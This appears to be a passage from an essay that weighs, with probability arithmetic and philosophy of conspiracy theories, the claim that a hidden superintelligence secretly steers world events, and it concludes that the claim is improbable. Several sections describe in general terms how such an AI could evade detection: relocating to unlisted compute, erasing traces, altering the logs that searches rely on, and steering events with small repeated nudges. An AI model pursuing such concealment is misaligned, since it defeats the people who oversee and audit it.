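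The laboratories have also begun to publish measurements of their internal progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. OpenAI had published its own record in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Nesov guesses that the strongest unreleased model on Anthropic's graph is a candidate for the next version of its Fable series, rather than a larger model meant for 2027 hardware.

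A company could leave a model off its graph, so inspection matters more. METR, an outside evaluator, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic allowed it to examine how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Someone who distrusts both organisations can check very little of this. For everyone else, the report is some reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff are hiding a superintelligence, though it isn't evidence about laboratories that nobody has inspected.

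### The Manhattan Project

Believers in hidden AI often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that a large technical project can stay secret. It cost about $2 billion at wartime prices and employed more than 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, many of them in towns the government had built for the project. Most of the workers didn't know what they were making. The project stayed secret from the public for about three years, until President Truman announced in August 1945 that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima.

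It had leaked well before then. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both physicists at Los Alamos, separately passed information about the bomb to Soviet intelligence. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper printed an article about a mysterious closed town in New Mexico and named its director, Robert Oppenheimer. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* compares a secret AI project to the Manhattan Project, whose managers hid it from Congress (apart from a few leaders) but not from the Soviet Union. The article predicts that the Chinese government would likewise find out about a secret American AI project, whether or not the American public did.

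So a government can hide a very large project from the public for several years, at least in wartime, when it has censors and workers who want to win. Hiding it from a rival's spies is harder. An AI project could employ far fewer people, which would make it easier to hide. But leading AI researchers know one another, and if a group of them stopped publishing and moved away without saying where, more than one person would notice, as Flyorov did when physicists stopped publishing on fission. We also know about the Manhattan Project because the US government announced it. Any project that has stayed secret to this day is missing from the record, so the known cases may make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

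The Manhattan Project stayed secret while it was preparing to act, but its first act in the war ended the secrecy. A hidden superintelligence is supposed to affect the world repeatedly and remain unknown, so the comparison fails on the point that matters most for the hypothesis. An escaped program would have no staff to betray it, an advantage no human project has had, but the people whose computers it used could still discover it.

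### Whether anything could steer world events

A hidden superintelligence might exist and still be unable to steer world events. Popper believed that conspirators rarely achieve what they set out to do, because social actions have unintended consequences. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, replies that some plainly do. Nobody can stage a coup without a conspiracy, and some coups succeed. In 1688 a group of English noblemen, a Dutch prince and several of the king's own officers plotted to remove James II, and the political order they established lasted. Even a plot that eventually fails can succeed in many of its steps. Pigden points out that if Popper's thesis were only that every plot eventually disappoints its plotters, it would be close to irrefutable, since something they would have disliked is bound to happen sooner or later.

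Pigden also mentions the Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991. Their coup failed, and its failure led to the collapse of the state they were trying to save, so they influenced history without steering it.

Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, argues more generally that a small group can't control the modern world because it contains too many independent people and institutions, each with its own goals and imperfect view of things. He applies this to the economy, to voters and to government agencies, which he describes as full of leaks and rumours. The argument is convincing against the claim that a hidden mind arranges everything. It is much weaker against the claim that a hidden mind arranges one thing, and Keeley's own definition of a conspiracy theory requires only that the plotters played a pivotal part in an event. He also observes that a lone gunman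 can change history because a president happens to drive past his window. Keeley takes this as a sign that nobody is in control, but it also means that very little force can be enough to change history at the right moment.

Could greater intelligence overcome the difficulty by predicting what all those people will do? Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, argue that for some systems it could not. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are good for a few days, but after about ten they are worse than a guess based on the local climate. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, then

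days of useful forecast = log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ error at the start).

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely therefore adds only about ten days, and a million times more precisely adds twenty. No amount of intelligence can remove the initial error, because both instruments and quantum physics limit how precise a measurement can be. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable in the same way, which would make people harder to manipulate over long periods. They grant that the statistics of a chaotic system can often be predicted even when its details can't.

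A reader of their article objected that we cope with bad weather mostly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it. Steering by repeated correction needs far less foresight than steering by plan. Suppose that public support for some policy drifts at random by about one percentage point a week. After 100 weeks without intervention, support will typically be about 10 points from where it began, in an unpredictable direction. An agent that closes a fifth of the gap every week will typically keep the gap under 2 points without predicting any week's drift.

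This answers the argument from chaos, but it requires the agent to act week after week, and each action is another chance to leave a trace. Another commenter noted that in a chaotic system the effect fades once the agent loses contact. The commenter also pointed out that other people are steering too, and that those who can react faster may cancel a clever push with much less intelligence. For example, a rival campaign that reads the same polls every morning might do this.

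The alternative is to act rarely, at a few decisive points. Pigden tells how George II, on coming to the British throne, put off naming his prime minister until Parliament had settled his income. The rival factions bid for his favour with public money, and he got more than any king before him. If Queen Caroline planned this, as Pigden thinks possible, she needed only to have one announcement delayed. Lord Hervey, a courtier who recorded the affair, could not decide whether the delay was policy or luck. Such moments suit a hidden agent well, but the agent has to recognise them in advance and know which way events will go afterwards, so it still needs to predict.

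The prior should therefore be lower the more control the claim asserts. People can tip one close vote, so a superintelligence could too. An agent could hold a policy in place for two years if it were willing to risk discovery a hundred times. The arguments from chaos and from the number of independent agents apply fully to the claim that somebody planned today's wars in detail thirty years ago.

### A sample prior

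Here is one way to combine these considerations for the human-made versions of the hypothesis, as of December 2026. Each percentage assumes that the rows above it are true.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system exists that is at least a year ahead of anything publicly known | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| It is a superintelligence | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| It conceals itself, and nobody has exposed it | 5% | 25% | 60% |
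| It causes some of the events we see | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| **All four** | **1 in 10 million** | **1 in 10,000** | **1 in 160** |

These figures are judgements, and another careful person could choose different ones. The first row allows for the small size of current training runs and for the secrecy about who rents which computers, but the known laboratories appear to be only months ahead of the public. The second row has the smallest numbers because a model a year ahead of today's would still be a long way from outperforming the best humans at nearly everything. That row is the best place to start for anyone who disputes the total. Raising its middle figure from 1 to 5 per cent gives a total of 1 in 2,000.

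The third row is more generous than the Manhattan Project would suggest, since a superintelligence should be better than generals at keeping a secret. It also already reflects that nobody has exposed such a system, so someone who adopts this prior can't lower it again for that reason. The fourth row counts modest steering, such as tipping a vote, and would have to be much lower for a claim of detailed control over decades.

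The three results span a wide range, so a single estimate should average them, weighted by how likely each column is to be right. Someone who gives the middle column an 80 per cent chance of being right and the other two 10 per cent each would get about 1 in 1,400, nearly all of it from the high column. Uncertainty about the numbers therefore makes the claim more probable than the middle column suggests, though still improbable. Starting from the middle figure, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 92, like the eighteen council votes, would raise the probability to about 1 in 110.

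### The danger of too many stages

Multiplying probabilities can make almost anything look very unlikely. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50 per cent chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall, but he won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Thirteen stages at a reasonable-looking 70 per cent each come to less than 1 per cent, so a skeptic can get a small number by dividing the claim into enough steps.

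Part of the trouble is that people forget to assume that the earlier stages have been passed. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than we thought, so the fifth should get a higher figure. Similarly, someone might give a 5 per cent chance that a computer program could hide from the whole world, and the same chance that it could steer events. But the last two rows of the table are about a superintelligence, which would be much better at both. Using 5 per cent in both rows would, for no good reason, make the middle result 40 times smaller.

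People are also reluctant to give a nearly certain stage a probability as high as 98 per cent, and they overlook other routes to the same result. A chain that began with "a government has a secret laboratory" would leave out companies and escaped programs, whose probabilities have to be added. The table's first row covers all of them. It helps to use few stages and to compare the product with a direct guess. If the product is 1 in 10,000 and the guess is still 1 in 20, either the guess or one of the rows is wrong, and it is worth finding out which.

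### Six guesses without a derivation

The 2025 LessWrong post that sorts hidden systems by owner gives a probability for each type: 35 to 40 per cent for a company that keeps its system in-house, 20 to 25 for a state that guards one as a national asset, 15 to 20 for a secret weapon, 10 to 15 for a network of unknown private actors, 5 to 10 for a well-meaning private project, and about 5 for a system that emerged without human oversight. The post gives short reasons for some of the figures, such as that corporate secrecy is normal and legal, but no calculation for any of them.

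The low figures add up to 90 per cent and the high ones to 115. If only one of the six can be true, the chance that there is no hidden system is at most 10 per cent, and the high figures cannot all be right. If the six are independent, so that several could exist at once, the chance of there being none is between 26 and 36 per cent. Either way, the poster would be saying, without having argued for it, that a hidden system is more likely than not.

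More charitably, the figures may be shares, since they add up to roughly 100 per cent, as the chances of who would own a hidden system if one existed should. In that case they are not evidence about whether one exists. The post is also about AGI rather than superintelligence, and it gives at least one of its figures as a forecast for the next five years. If we still put its highest figure, 40 per cent for a company with a secret system, in the first row of the table and use the middle figures in the other three rows, the result is 1 in 2,500.

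## What missing evidence shows when the suspect can hide

Physicists took 26 years to detect neutrinos after Wolfgang Pauli proposed them in 1930, because the particles pass through almost everything. Keeley asks us to imagine neutrinos that also tried to avoid detection. We would then learn much less from a failed experiment about whether they exist. He argues that people who investigate conspiracies are always in this position, because their suspects, unlike nature, hide evidence and plant false evidence.

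Keeley doesn't think unfalsifiability is what makes bad conspiracy theories bad. President Nixon misled the Watergate investigators. Oliver North, a White House aide, misled those investigating the Iran-Contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and sent money to Nicaraguan rebels. In both cases, investigators would have given up too early if they had dropped every suspicion that the evidence seemed to contradict.

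Keeley argues that the problem with such a theory is that it requires more and more distrust as searches fail. His example is the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people. According to one theory, agents of a federal bureau had been watching the bombers, lost track of them, and covered up the failure. At first, this requires only a few liars. But the FBI then investigated and reported no such thing, so for the theory to hold, the FBI must be lying too, and so must any journalists who came across the truth and kept quiet. We rely on institutions for nearly everything we know. Few of us have checked that the platypus is a mammal or that gold is an element. Each institution we must distrust to accept a theory therefore makes the theory harder to believe.

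A hidden superintelligence could deceive the FBI instead of recruiting it, so the number of liars would stay small even as more institutions were fooled. This also makes the claim harder to believe, by an amount we can calculate.

### What a failed search is worth

The detection probability is the chance that a given search would have found traces of the agent if the agent existed. If the search never reports traces that aren't there, then

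probability after a failed search = prior × (1 − detection probability) ÷ (1 − prior × detection probability).

If the prior probability is 1 per cent, 1,000 out of 100,000 possible worlds contain the agent. A search with a 90 per cent chance of detecting the agent finds it in 900 of them. If the search finds nothing, the remaining possibilities are 100 worlds with an undiscovered agent and 99,000 with no agent, so the probability falls to about 0.1 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, it falls only to about 0.5 per cent. If the search had no chance of finding the agent, the probability stays at 1 per cent, however long or expensive the search was.

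The same arithmetic applies to Keeley's point about growing distrust. Suppose a power company, a bank's fraud department and a team of network engineers each had an even chance of noticing a hidden program, and none of them did. Anyone who still believes in the program has to accept that it got past all three, which had a 1 in 8 chance of happening. This lowers a prior of 1 per cent to about 0.13 per cent. The calculation assumes the searches are independent. If all three relied on the same activity log and the program had altered it, they amount to one search.

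The detection probability is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's database covers about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If a hidden program were equally likely to be running on any part of that capacity, inspectors who visited every listed site and were sure to recognise the program there would have about a 46 per cent chance of finding it. But the database is public, so the program could read it and move to an unlisted site, and the inspectors' chance might then be close to zero. Planting a harmless decoy can test a search, but the rate at which searchers find it is only an upper limit on the detection probability, since a superintelligence should hide better than a decoy.

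If someone starts from the sample prior for a human-made superintelligence, only searches that the prior doesn't already account for can lower their estimate further.

### The perfect hider

A perfect hider is an agent assumed to leave no trace that any search could find. Suppose that the prior of 1 per cent consists of 0.8 per cent for an ordinary hider, which each search has a 90 per cent chance of finding, and 0.2 per cent for a perfect one. Independent searches that find nothing change the probabilities like this:

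| Failed searches | Ordinary hider | Perfect hider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.200% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.201% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.008% | 0.202% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0.202% | 0.20% |

However many more searches fail, the total will never fall below about 0.2 per cent. That remainder comes entirely from the prior, though a believer would be right to say that science has not eliminated the hypothesis. Someone who had given the perfect hider a thousandth of the original 1 per cent, instead of a fifth, would end up at 0.001 per cent after the same searches, and no search can settle which starting figure is right.

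There are reasons to assign a low probability to a perfect hider. To steer world events, it would have to act on markets or armies repeatedly without ever leaving evidence that could expose it, now or with the instruments of the next century. Many agents that people call undetectable would only be very good at hiding. If each search has a 5 per cent chance of finding such an agent, 45 independent failures cut the odds that it exists to a tenth of their starting value. The odds fall slowly, but further failed searches would keep lowering them.

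Failed searches also change the claim itself. Before any search, four fifths of its probability belonged to an agent that could be caught. After two failures, 96 per cent of the remaining probability belongs to the perfect hider. So a believer who keeps the same confidence throughout has, without saying so, replaced a claim mainly about the ordinary hider with a much less testable one mainly about the perfect hider.

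### Why an absence of traces cannot confirm the claim

Keeley goes a step too far when he writes that a lack of evidence "can and ought to be construed as supporting" a conspiracy theory. The rule that forbids this is called conservation of expected evidence. Before a search, the probabilities we would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, must average out to the probability we hold now. For the search with a detection probability of 90 per cent,

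(0.9% × 100%) + (99.1% × 0.1%) ≈ 1%.

The search has a 0.9 per cent chance of finding the agent, which would make the claim certain, and a 99.1 per cent chance of finding nothing. Because finding the agent would raise the claim's probability, finding nothing must lower it. Anyone who says that finding nothing supports the claim must also say that finding traces would count against it, and hardly any believer would say that about a captured program.

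Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, objects to Keeley on similar grounds. She finds it hard to imagine how evidence that seems to contradict a conspiracy could be more probable if the conspiracy is real than if it isn't. At best it is equally probable either way, which makes it neutral.

Missing evidence can still suggest that something is hidden, if we would otherwise expect to find that evidence. Flyorov noticed that Western journals had gone silent on nuclear fission. This was good evidence of a secret project, because without one physicists would have gone on publishing. If papers had kept appearing, that would have been evidence against a secret project. A lack of traces of a hidden superintelligence isn't suspicious in this way, because we would expect to find none if it didn't exist.

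A clean search favours a superintelligence only slightly, even if a defender is right that any trace we find must be the work of some clumsier agent. In the table, ruling out the ordinary hider raised the probability of the perfect hider from 0.200 to 0.202 per cent. The probability that the ordinary hider lost was split between the perfect hider and "nobody is hiding" in proportion to their existing probabilities, so the odds between those two are still 1 to 495.

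### How many traces an event leaves

Boudry gives a reason to expect a high probability of detection. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's observation that a single event usually has many separate effects, any few of which would show that it happened. Carol Cleland, a philosopher of science, has used this to explain why the perfect crime is so difficult. A burglar leaves footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, and wiping away the fingerprints doesn't remove the footprints. A conspiracy involves several people planning over time, so it should leave more traces than one burglar.

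Al-Qaeda tried hard to hide its preparations for the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Boudry reports that the CIA and the FBI together had enough information to work out the plot beforehand. They were rivals and did not share it. On the evening of the attacks, the CIA's director could already tell the president who was responsible. If the government had blown up the towers, as some people claim, it would have needed weeks of work inside two occupied buildings. Thousands of people have looked for evidence of that work without finding a document or a confession.

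Boudry adds that the meaning of missing evidence changes with time. Just after an event, nobody has looked properly, so finding nothing means little. Years later, a believer must either accept that a diligent investigation would have found something or say that the investigators joined the cover-up. The second choice makes the plot larger, and a larger plot leaves more traces, so the believer needs a still larger plot to explain their absence. The theory that someone hired Lee Harvey Oswald to kill President Kennedy needs only a few plotters at first, but many more once it has to explain why an official commission concluded that he acted alone.

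In Boudry's regress, believers add more conspirators and make them cleverer. A hidden superintelligence could do without the extra conspirators and is supposed to be very clever from the start, so the regress has less force against it than against any human plot. The number of traces still matters. Suppose that an agent has to act a hundred times to hold a policy in place for two years, and that each act leaves twenty traces. If it has a 99 per cent chance of erasing each trace, about 20 of the 2,000 will survive on average, and the chance that none does is about 2 in a billion. If it has a 99.99 per cent chance of erasing each one, the chance that none survives is 82 per cent. Great skill therefore helps enormously, but the defender has to claim a specific and very high level of it.

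A surviving trace is also useless until someone recognises it, as the CIA and FBI found. If 20 traces survive and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being noticed by someone who understands it, the chance of detection is only about 18 per cent. Electronic traces may also be less independent than footprints, because a program that controlled a company's central records could delete thousands of entries with one command. Boudry cites the argument that the internet has made secrets harder to keep. That is probably true for people, but the internet has also moved many of the world's records onto machines that a program might be able to enter.

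### Whether the rule against clever conspirators begs the question

Boudry notices a problem with his own rule against "preternaturally intelligent and powerful" plotters. Perfectly hidden conspiracies would be missing from the record, so anyone who infers from the known failures that no plotters can hide everything is assuming the conclusion. Boudry replies that this argument protects every conspiracy theory equally, including theories that contradict one another. His reply is a good reason not to believe any particular theory, but it isn't a reason to think that no perfect conspiracy exists.

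Applying the rule to a hidden superintelligence would beg the question, because it would reject the hypothesis by definition, before anyone had searched. The rule is also unnecessary here, because the probability calculation already accounts for the agent's great ability. That ability makes detection less likely, so failed searches are weaker evidence against the claim, but a claim that such a capable agent exists has to start with a lower prior probability.

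The rule is meant for abilities that a defender adds later. Suppose a defender says that the hidden program can falsify any electronic record, so inspectors compare the paper readings from a data centre's electricity meter with its official accounts, and the two match. If the defender then says that the program can also forge paper, they have added that ability only to explain why the inspection found no discrepancy.

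### When a belief seals itself

Napolitano calls a belief self-sealing when the believer uses the supposed conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence that could turn up in normal circumstances. She argues that the fault is in how a person holds the belief, so two people can hold the same theory while only one of them is irrational.

Napolitano considers two ways in which it might be rational to keep believing in a secret plot whatever the evidence. The believer might be certain, but nobody can be rationally certain that a secret plot exists. Or the evidence might be equally probable with and without the plot. Napolitano thinks this holds for all possible evidence only when the claim is very vague, such as "someone arranged the attacks and is hiding the truth". A claim that names the plotters and the method limits what they could have faked. If the claim is that explosives brought down the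 towers, a lack of explosive residue counts against it. The claim that a hidden mind is behind events and covers its tracks is as vague as "someone arranged the attacks".

A defender of the theory can object that conspirators read what their accusers publish and change their behaviour, so a failed prediction proves little. This worry is serious for a superintelligence, which could presumably read everything. Napolitano answers that if a suspect can spoil every prediction we make, we should suspend judgement. We could no longer test the theory, but that would give us no reason to believe it.

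Her account also suggests asking whether someone distrusted a source before it contradicted them. She imagines Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding this. If Anna already had good, independent reasons to distrust doctors, she may reasonably ignore what they tell her. If she trusted them until they disagreed with her, and now concludes that the companies must have paid them off, she is using the theory to protect itself from contrary evidence. Similarly, one can ask someone who dismisses an outside inspection of an AI laboratory whether they thought the inspectors were honest and competent before the report came out.

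Particularists, who want to judge each conspiracy theory on its own merits, think that critics make too much of self-sealing. One of them, Hagen, in *Conspiracy Theories and the Failure of Intellectual Critique*, accuses social scientists of errors that consistently disparage conspiracy theorists. Particularists reply that critics switch between a harmless and a damaging meaning of "self-sealing". In the harmless sense, any theory can survive any evidence if its defenders change enough auxiliary hypotheses, as scientists also do. The damaging charge is that believers refuse all contrary evidence, and there is some evidence that they don't. In experiments published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in 2024, short conversations with a chatbot that presented counterevidence reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted.

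Particularists make a similar complaint about Boudry's rule. If "preternaturally intelligent and powerful" only means having a billionaire's money and contacts, many real people qualify. If it means something much stronger, few popular conspiracy theories require it. Particularists seem to be right about ordinary conspiracy theories, but their defence doesn't help the hidden-superintelligence hypothesis, which does require the stronger kind. Their main advice is to look at the details and consider how much each added assumption lowers a theory's probability, which requires the same arithmetic as before.

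*Genuine Generalism* (2025) proposes defining conspiracy theories as theories undermined by the testimony of people who know better. That is a sensible test for most theories, but it is weaker here because computer security experts are the people a hidden superintelligence would need to deceive.

### Glorious and desperate rescues

When a search finds nothing, we can blame the claim or the search. In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) use Bayes' rule to work out how to divide the blame. Suppose a search finds nothing, and a believer and a skeptic had both given a 90 per cent chance that it was good enough to find the agent if it exists. Before the search, the believer gave the agent's existence a probability of 90 per cent and the skeptic gave it 1 per cent.

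| | Agent exists: before | Agent exists: after | Search is good enough: before | Search is good enough: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 90% | 47% | 90% | 47% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 0.1% | 90% | 89.9% |

The skeptic hardly doubts the search, while the believer loses almost half of their original confidence in it. Both have followed the same rule from different priors, though the believer's doubt looks like an excuse to the skeptic. Poth and Dolega conclude that resisting contrary evidence isn't irrational in itself. But if a second, independent search of the same quality also fails, the believer's confidence in the claim should fall to about 8 per cent, and a believer who is still at 90 per cent is no longer following the rule.

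Poth and Dolega borrow two terms from the philosopher Michael Strevens for the outcomes of such a defence. In a glorious rescue, the defender is right to keep the central claim and give up an auxiliary hypothesis. Le Verrier did this when he kept Newton's theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers already knew all the planets. In a desperate rescue, the defender keeps a badly supported claim by giving up a better-supported auxiliary hypothesis. Their political example of a glorious rescue is Watergate, where investigators assumed that the White House was covering something up and Nixon's tapes later showed that it was. Their example of a desperate rescue is the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph shows Gates being vaccinated, so a believer has to suppose that he bribed the nurse to inject salt water.

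The difference lies mostly in the track record. Newton's theory had succeeded for more than a century when Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, so it made sense to suspect an unknown planet before doubting the theory. The hidden-superintelligence hypothesis has no successful predictions, so for now the claim that the agent erased its traces is a desperate rescue. It would start to look like a glorious one if a defender predicted which backup tapes would differ from the live records, and how, and auditors then found those differences. Poth and Dolega admit that some of science's glorious rescues may have seemed desperate at the time, and that their account doesn't settle every case.

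### Leaks by human helpers

How likely a cover-up is to hold is partly a question about people, and there has been one well-known attempt to answer it with a formula. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, calculates the chance L that a secret has come out after t years:

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, p is the chance that each person reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident, and φ is the chance that at least one of them does.

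Grimes estimated p, the chance that any one person who knows a secret exposes it in a given year, from three secrets that came out. Up to 30,000 people knew for about six years about PRISM, the US National Security Agency surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. About 6,700 people knew for 25 years about the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. About 500 people knew for six years about unreliable forensic work at the FBI. If each secret had an even chance of coming out in the time it was kept, p is about 4 in a million for the first two and about 1 in 4,000 for the FBI. Grimes used the lowest figure, which favours the conspirators. At that rate, if the moon landings had been faked and all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in the 1960s had known, the chance of exposure would have reached 95 per cent in less than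 four years.

The results depend heavily on who counts as a conspirator. According to Mother Jones' *This Chart Shows Why Your Conspiracy Theory Is Really Dumb*, a climate hoax that began in 1988 would have come out by 1992 if whole scientific organisations took part, but not until 2015 if only published climate scientists did. Most employees of a large organisation know very little about its secrets, so counting all of them overstates the chance of exposure. Estimating p from exposed secrets probably has the same effect, because the best-kept ones are missing from the data. However, the model covers only leaks from insiders. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch skeptics' site, points out that outsiders can also uncover a plot, so on average the model underestimates the chance of exposure.

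The mathematics also has faults. Since φ can't exceed 1, the formula gives a secret known to everybody on Earth a 5 per cent chance of lasting three years. Grimes also let the number of conspirators fall as they died, but put the reduced number into a formula that assumes a constant one. The chance that the secret had *already* come out could then fall over time, which is impossible. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, wrote that the original analysis was conservative and that its conclusions should survive a correction, though someone ought to check. A critic replied that there is reason to doubt a method if correcting a major error doesn't change its conclusions.

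Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people "quickly become untenable". That depends on how much risk the conspirators will accept. The formula gives these chances of a leak within ten years:

| People who know | p = 4 in a million | p = 1 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 89% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 21% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

With Grimes's preferred p, a thousand people would probably keep their secret for a decade, and a smaller group would be even less likely to be exposed. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, complained of hearing Grimes's paper cited on a BBC religious slot as evidence for the resurrection of Christ, presumably on the grounds that the disciples could not have kept a fraud secret. Yet for twelve people over fifty years, the formula gives about a 0.25 per cent chance of exposure.

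A secret government project to build a superintelligence would belong near the top of the table. An escaped program that no human knows about belongs in the bottom row, because only outsiders could expose it. An agent might also employ people who think they work for an ordinary company. These employees couldn't reveal the secret, but they could publish a strange invoice that someone else might be able to interpret.

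### An agent that controls all our evidence

In 1641 the philosopher René Descartes imagined a supremely powerful and cunning demon devoted to deceiving him, so that the sky, the earth and everything else outside his mind were illusions. A hidden superintelligence with this much control would decide what every instrument showed and what every witness remembered. No observation could count against its existence, because it could have produced any observation.

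Assuming that a hidden superintelligence controls all our evidence removes the grounds for believing in it. People come to suspect one because they have read that computers are powerful, that laboratories hold back their best models, or that a market moved strangely one afternoon. An agent that controlled all our evidence would control those reports too, and there may be no laboratories or markets. The prior probability also loses its support, since the estimates of what chips cost and how far ahead a secret project could be were also evidence.

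The strange market move would be a real clue if the agent were dropping hints, but we can't know that it likes to drop hints without information about its wishes, and all our information comes from the agent. Sceptical theism, the view that we can't judge what reasons God might have, raises a related worry about what we can still claim to know.

None of this proves that no such deceiver exists. The claim keeps whatever probability someone gave it before considering any evidence, and no event can be a reason to raise it.

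Keeley sees a milder version of the same collapse in Holocaust denial. He quotes the writer Robert Anton Wilson's point that a conspiracy able to deceive us about six million deaths could deceive us about anything, including whether the Second World War took place. Keeley answers that at some point we have to reject such a theory to have good grounds for believing anything else. He doesn't say exactly where that point is, only that we reach it when accepting a theory requires more scepticism "than we can stomach".

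A defender can avoid the collapse by limiting the agent's control. Suppose the program can alter anything online but not what people see in person. Any online reports that led the defender to suspect it are then doubtful, but other evidence is still sound, and some of it could expose the program. If the official website says that a council approved a data centre by seven votes to two, anyone who was in the room can say whether that count is right.

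## Hidden gods and what their critics and defenders worked out

Long before computers existed, people argued about gods who, like a hidden superintelligence, would far surpass us, act for a purpose and stay out of sight. Theologians and their critics have already tried most of the arguments that people now make about such a superintelligence, and they have found the drawbacks of several.

### Homer's gods and their successors

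In Homer, whatever happens on the plain before Troy reflects plots among the gods. Popper thought that people who explain every war or slump by a secret plot hold a version of the same belief, with bankers or some other powerful group replacing the gods they no longer believe in. He again objected that actions have unintended consequences, as when a villager who urgently needs to sell a house lowers house prices just by putting it on the market.

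A hidden superintelligence would fill the role of a hidden god better than bankers, who have only human abilities. That may be part of the idea's appeal, but its appeal doesn't show that it is false.

Popper attacks the theory that every social event is exactly what some group of plotters planned. Pigden objects in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* that hardly anyone believes this. Even paranoid politicians try to thwart their enemies' plots, so they must think that plots can fail. Pigden adds that Homer's gods don't fit the theory either, because they form factions that obstruct one another, and the result isn't always what either side intended. Popper may have been criticising a lazy way of doing social science, in which case he and Pigden disagree less than Pigden supposes.

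Two hidden superintelligences could obstruct each other in the same way, and then nobody could infer either one's goals from events. But a defender who proposes a second superintelligence to explain why the first one failed needs separate grounds for believing the second exists.

After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, some people blamed a vengeful God, and others blamed the Israeli, American or Indian government for setting off nuclear weapons under water. In *Conspiracy Theories and Religious Worldviews*, Hesse and Weidemann (2025) discuss a common explanation of both reactions, that people are too ready to see agents at work. Mistaking the wind in the grass for a predator does little harm, while mistaking a predator for the wind can be fatal. If this explanation is right, people would suspect a hidden agent behind disasters whether or not one existed, so the suspicion is weak evidence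 for one, just as a theory made with Boudry's recipe is. Hesse and Weidemann nevertheless side with the particularists, and extend particularism to religious worldviews, because it can also be a mistake to see only coincidence.

### The invisible gardener

The best-known attack on belief in a hidden agent is a story that the philosopher Antony Flew adapted from John Wisdom and presented to the Socratic Club at Oxford. In Philosophy Now's *Theology and Falsification A Golden Jubilee Celebration*, Flew recalled that the club's debates about God had become sterile because one side kept insisting that talk about God had no literal meaning, which the other side found intolerable.

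*Theology & Falsification* (Flew, Hare and Mitchell, 1971) includes a story about two explorers who find a jungle clearing with many flowers and weeds. One says a gardener must tend it, and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody. The believer suggests the gardener is invisible, so they put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds. Nobody cries out, the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer concludes the gardener is also intangible, odourless, silent and immune to electric shocks. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from none at all.

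Flew calls this "death by a thousand qualifications". Asserting something means denying its opposite, so we can find out what people mean by asking what they would count against it. If nothing would count against it, he thinks they have stopped asserting anything, perhaps without noticing. His religious example is the statement that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of cancer and no help comes, believers add that God's love is not merely human, or that we can't fathom it. Flew asks what this love guarantees if it is compatible with whatever happens.

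The believer's qualifications all concern how the gardener gets in undetected. The believer never withdraws the claim that the gardener looks after the plants, and the explorers never test it. They could have compared the clearing with fifty others on similar soil. If it had no more flowers and no fewer weeds than the rest, that would be evidence against any gardener who makes a difference, even one the dogs couldn't detect. The same kind of comparison could test the claim that a superintelligence is steering events, however well it hides its methods.

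### Replies to Flew

R. M. Hare conceded Flew's point, then raised a different one. He described a lunatic who believes that all the dons at Oxford want to murder him. His friends introduce him to the kindest dons they can find, but he attributes their kindness to "diabolical cunning". By Flew's test the lunatic asserts nothing, yet his belief plainly matters because it governs how he lives. Hare invented the word *blik* for a basic attitude of this kind, and he thought that everyone has them. He trusted his car's steering, for example, but no number of safe journeys could have proved to someone with the opposite blik that the steel wouldn't break on the next one.

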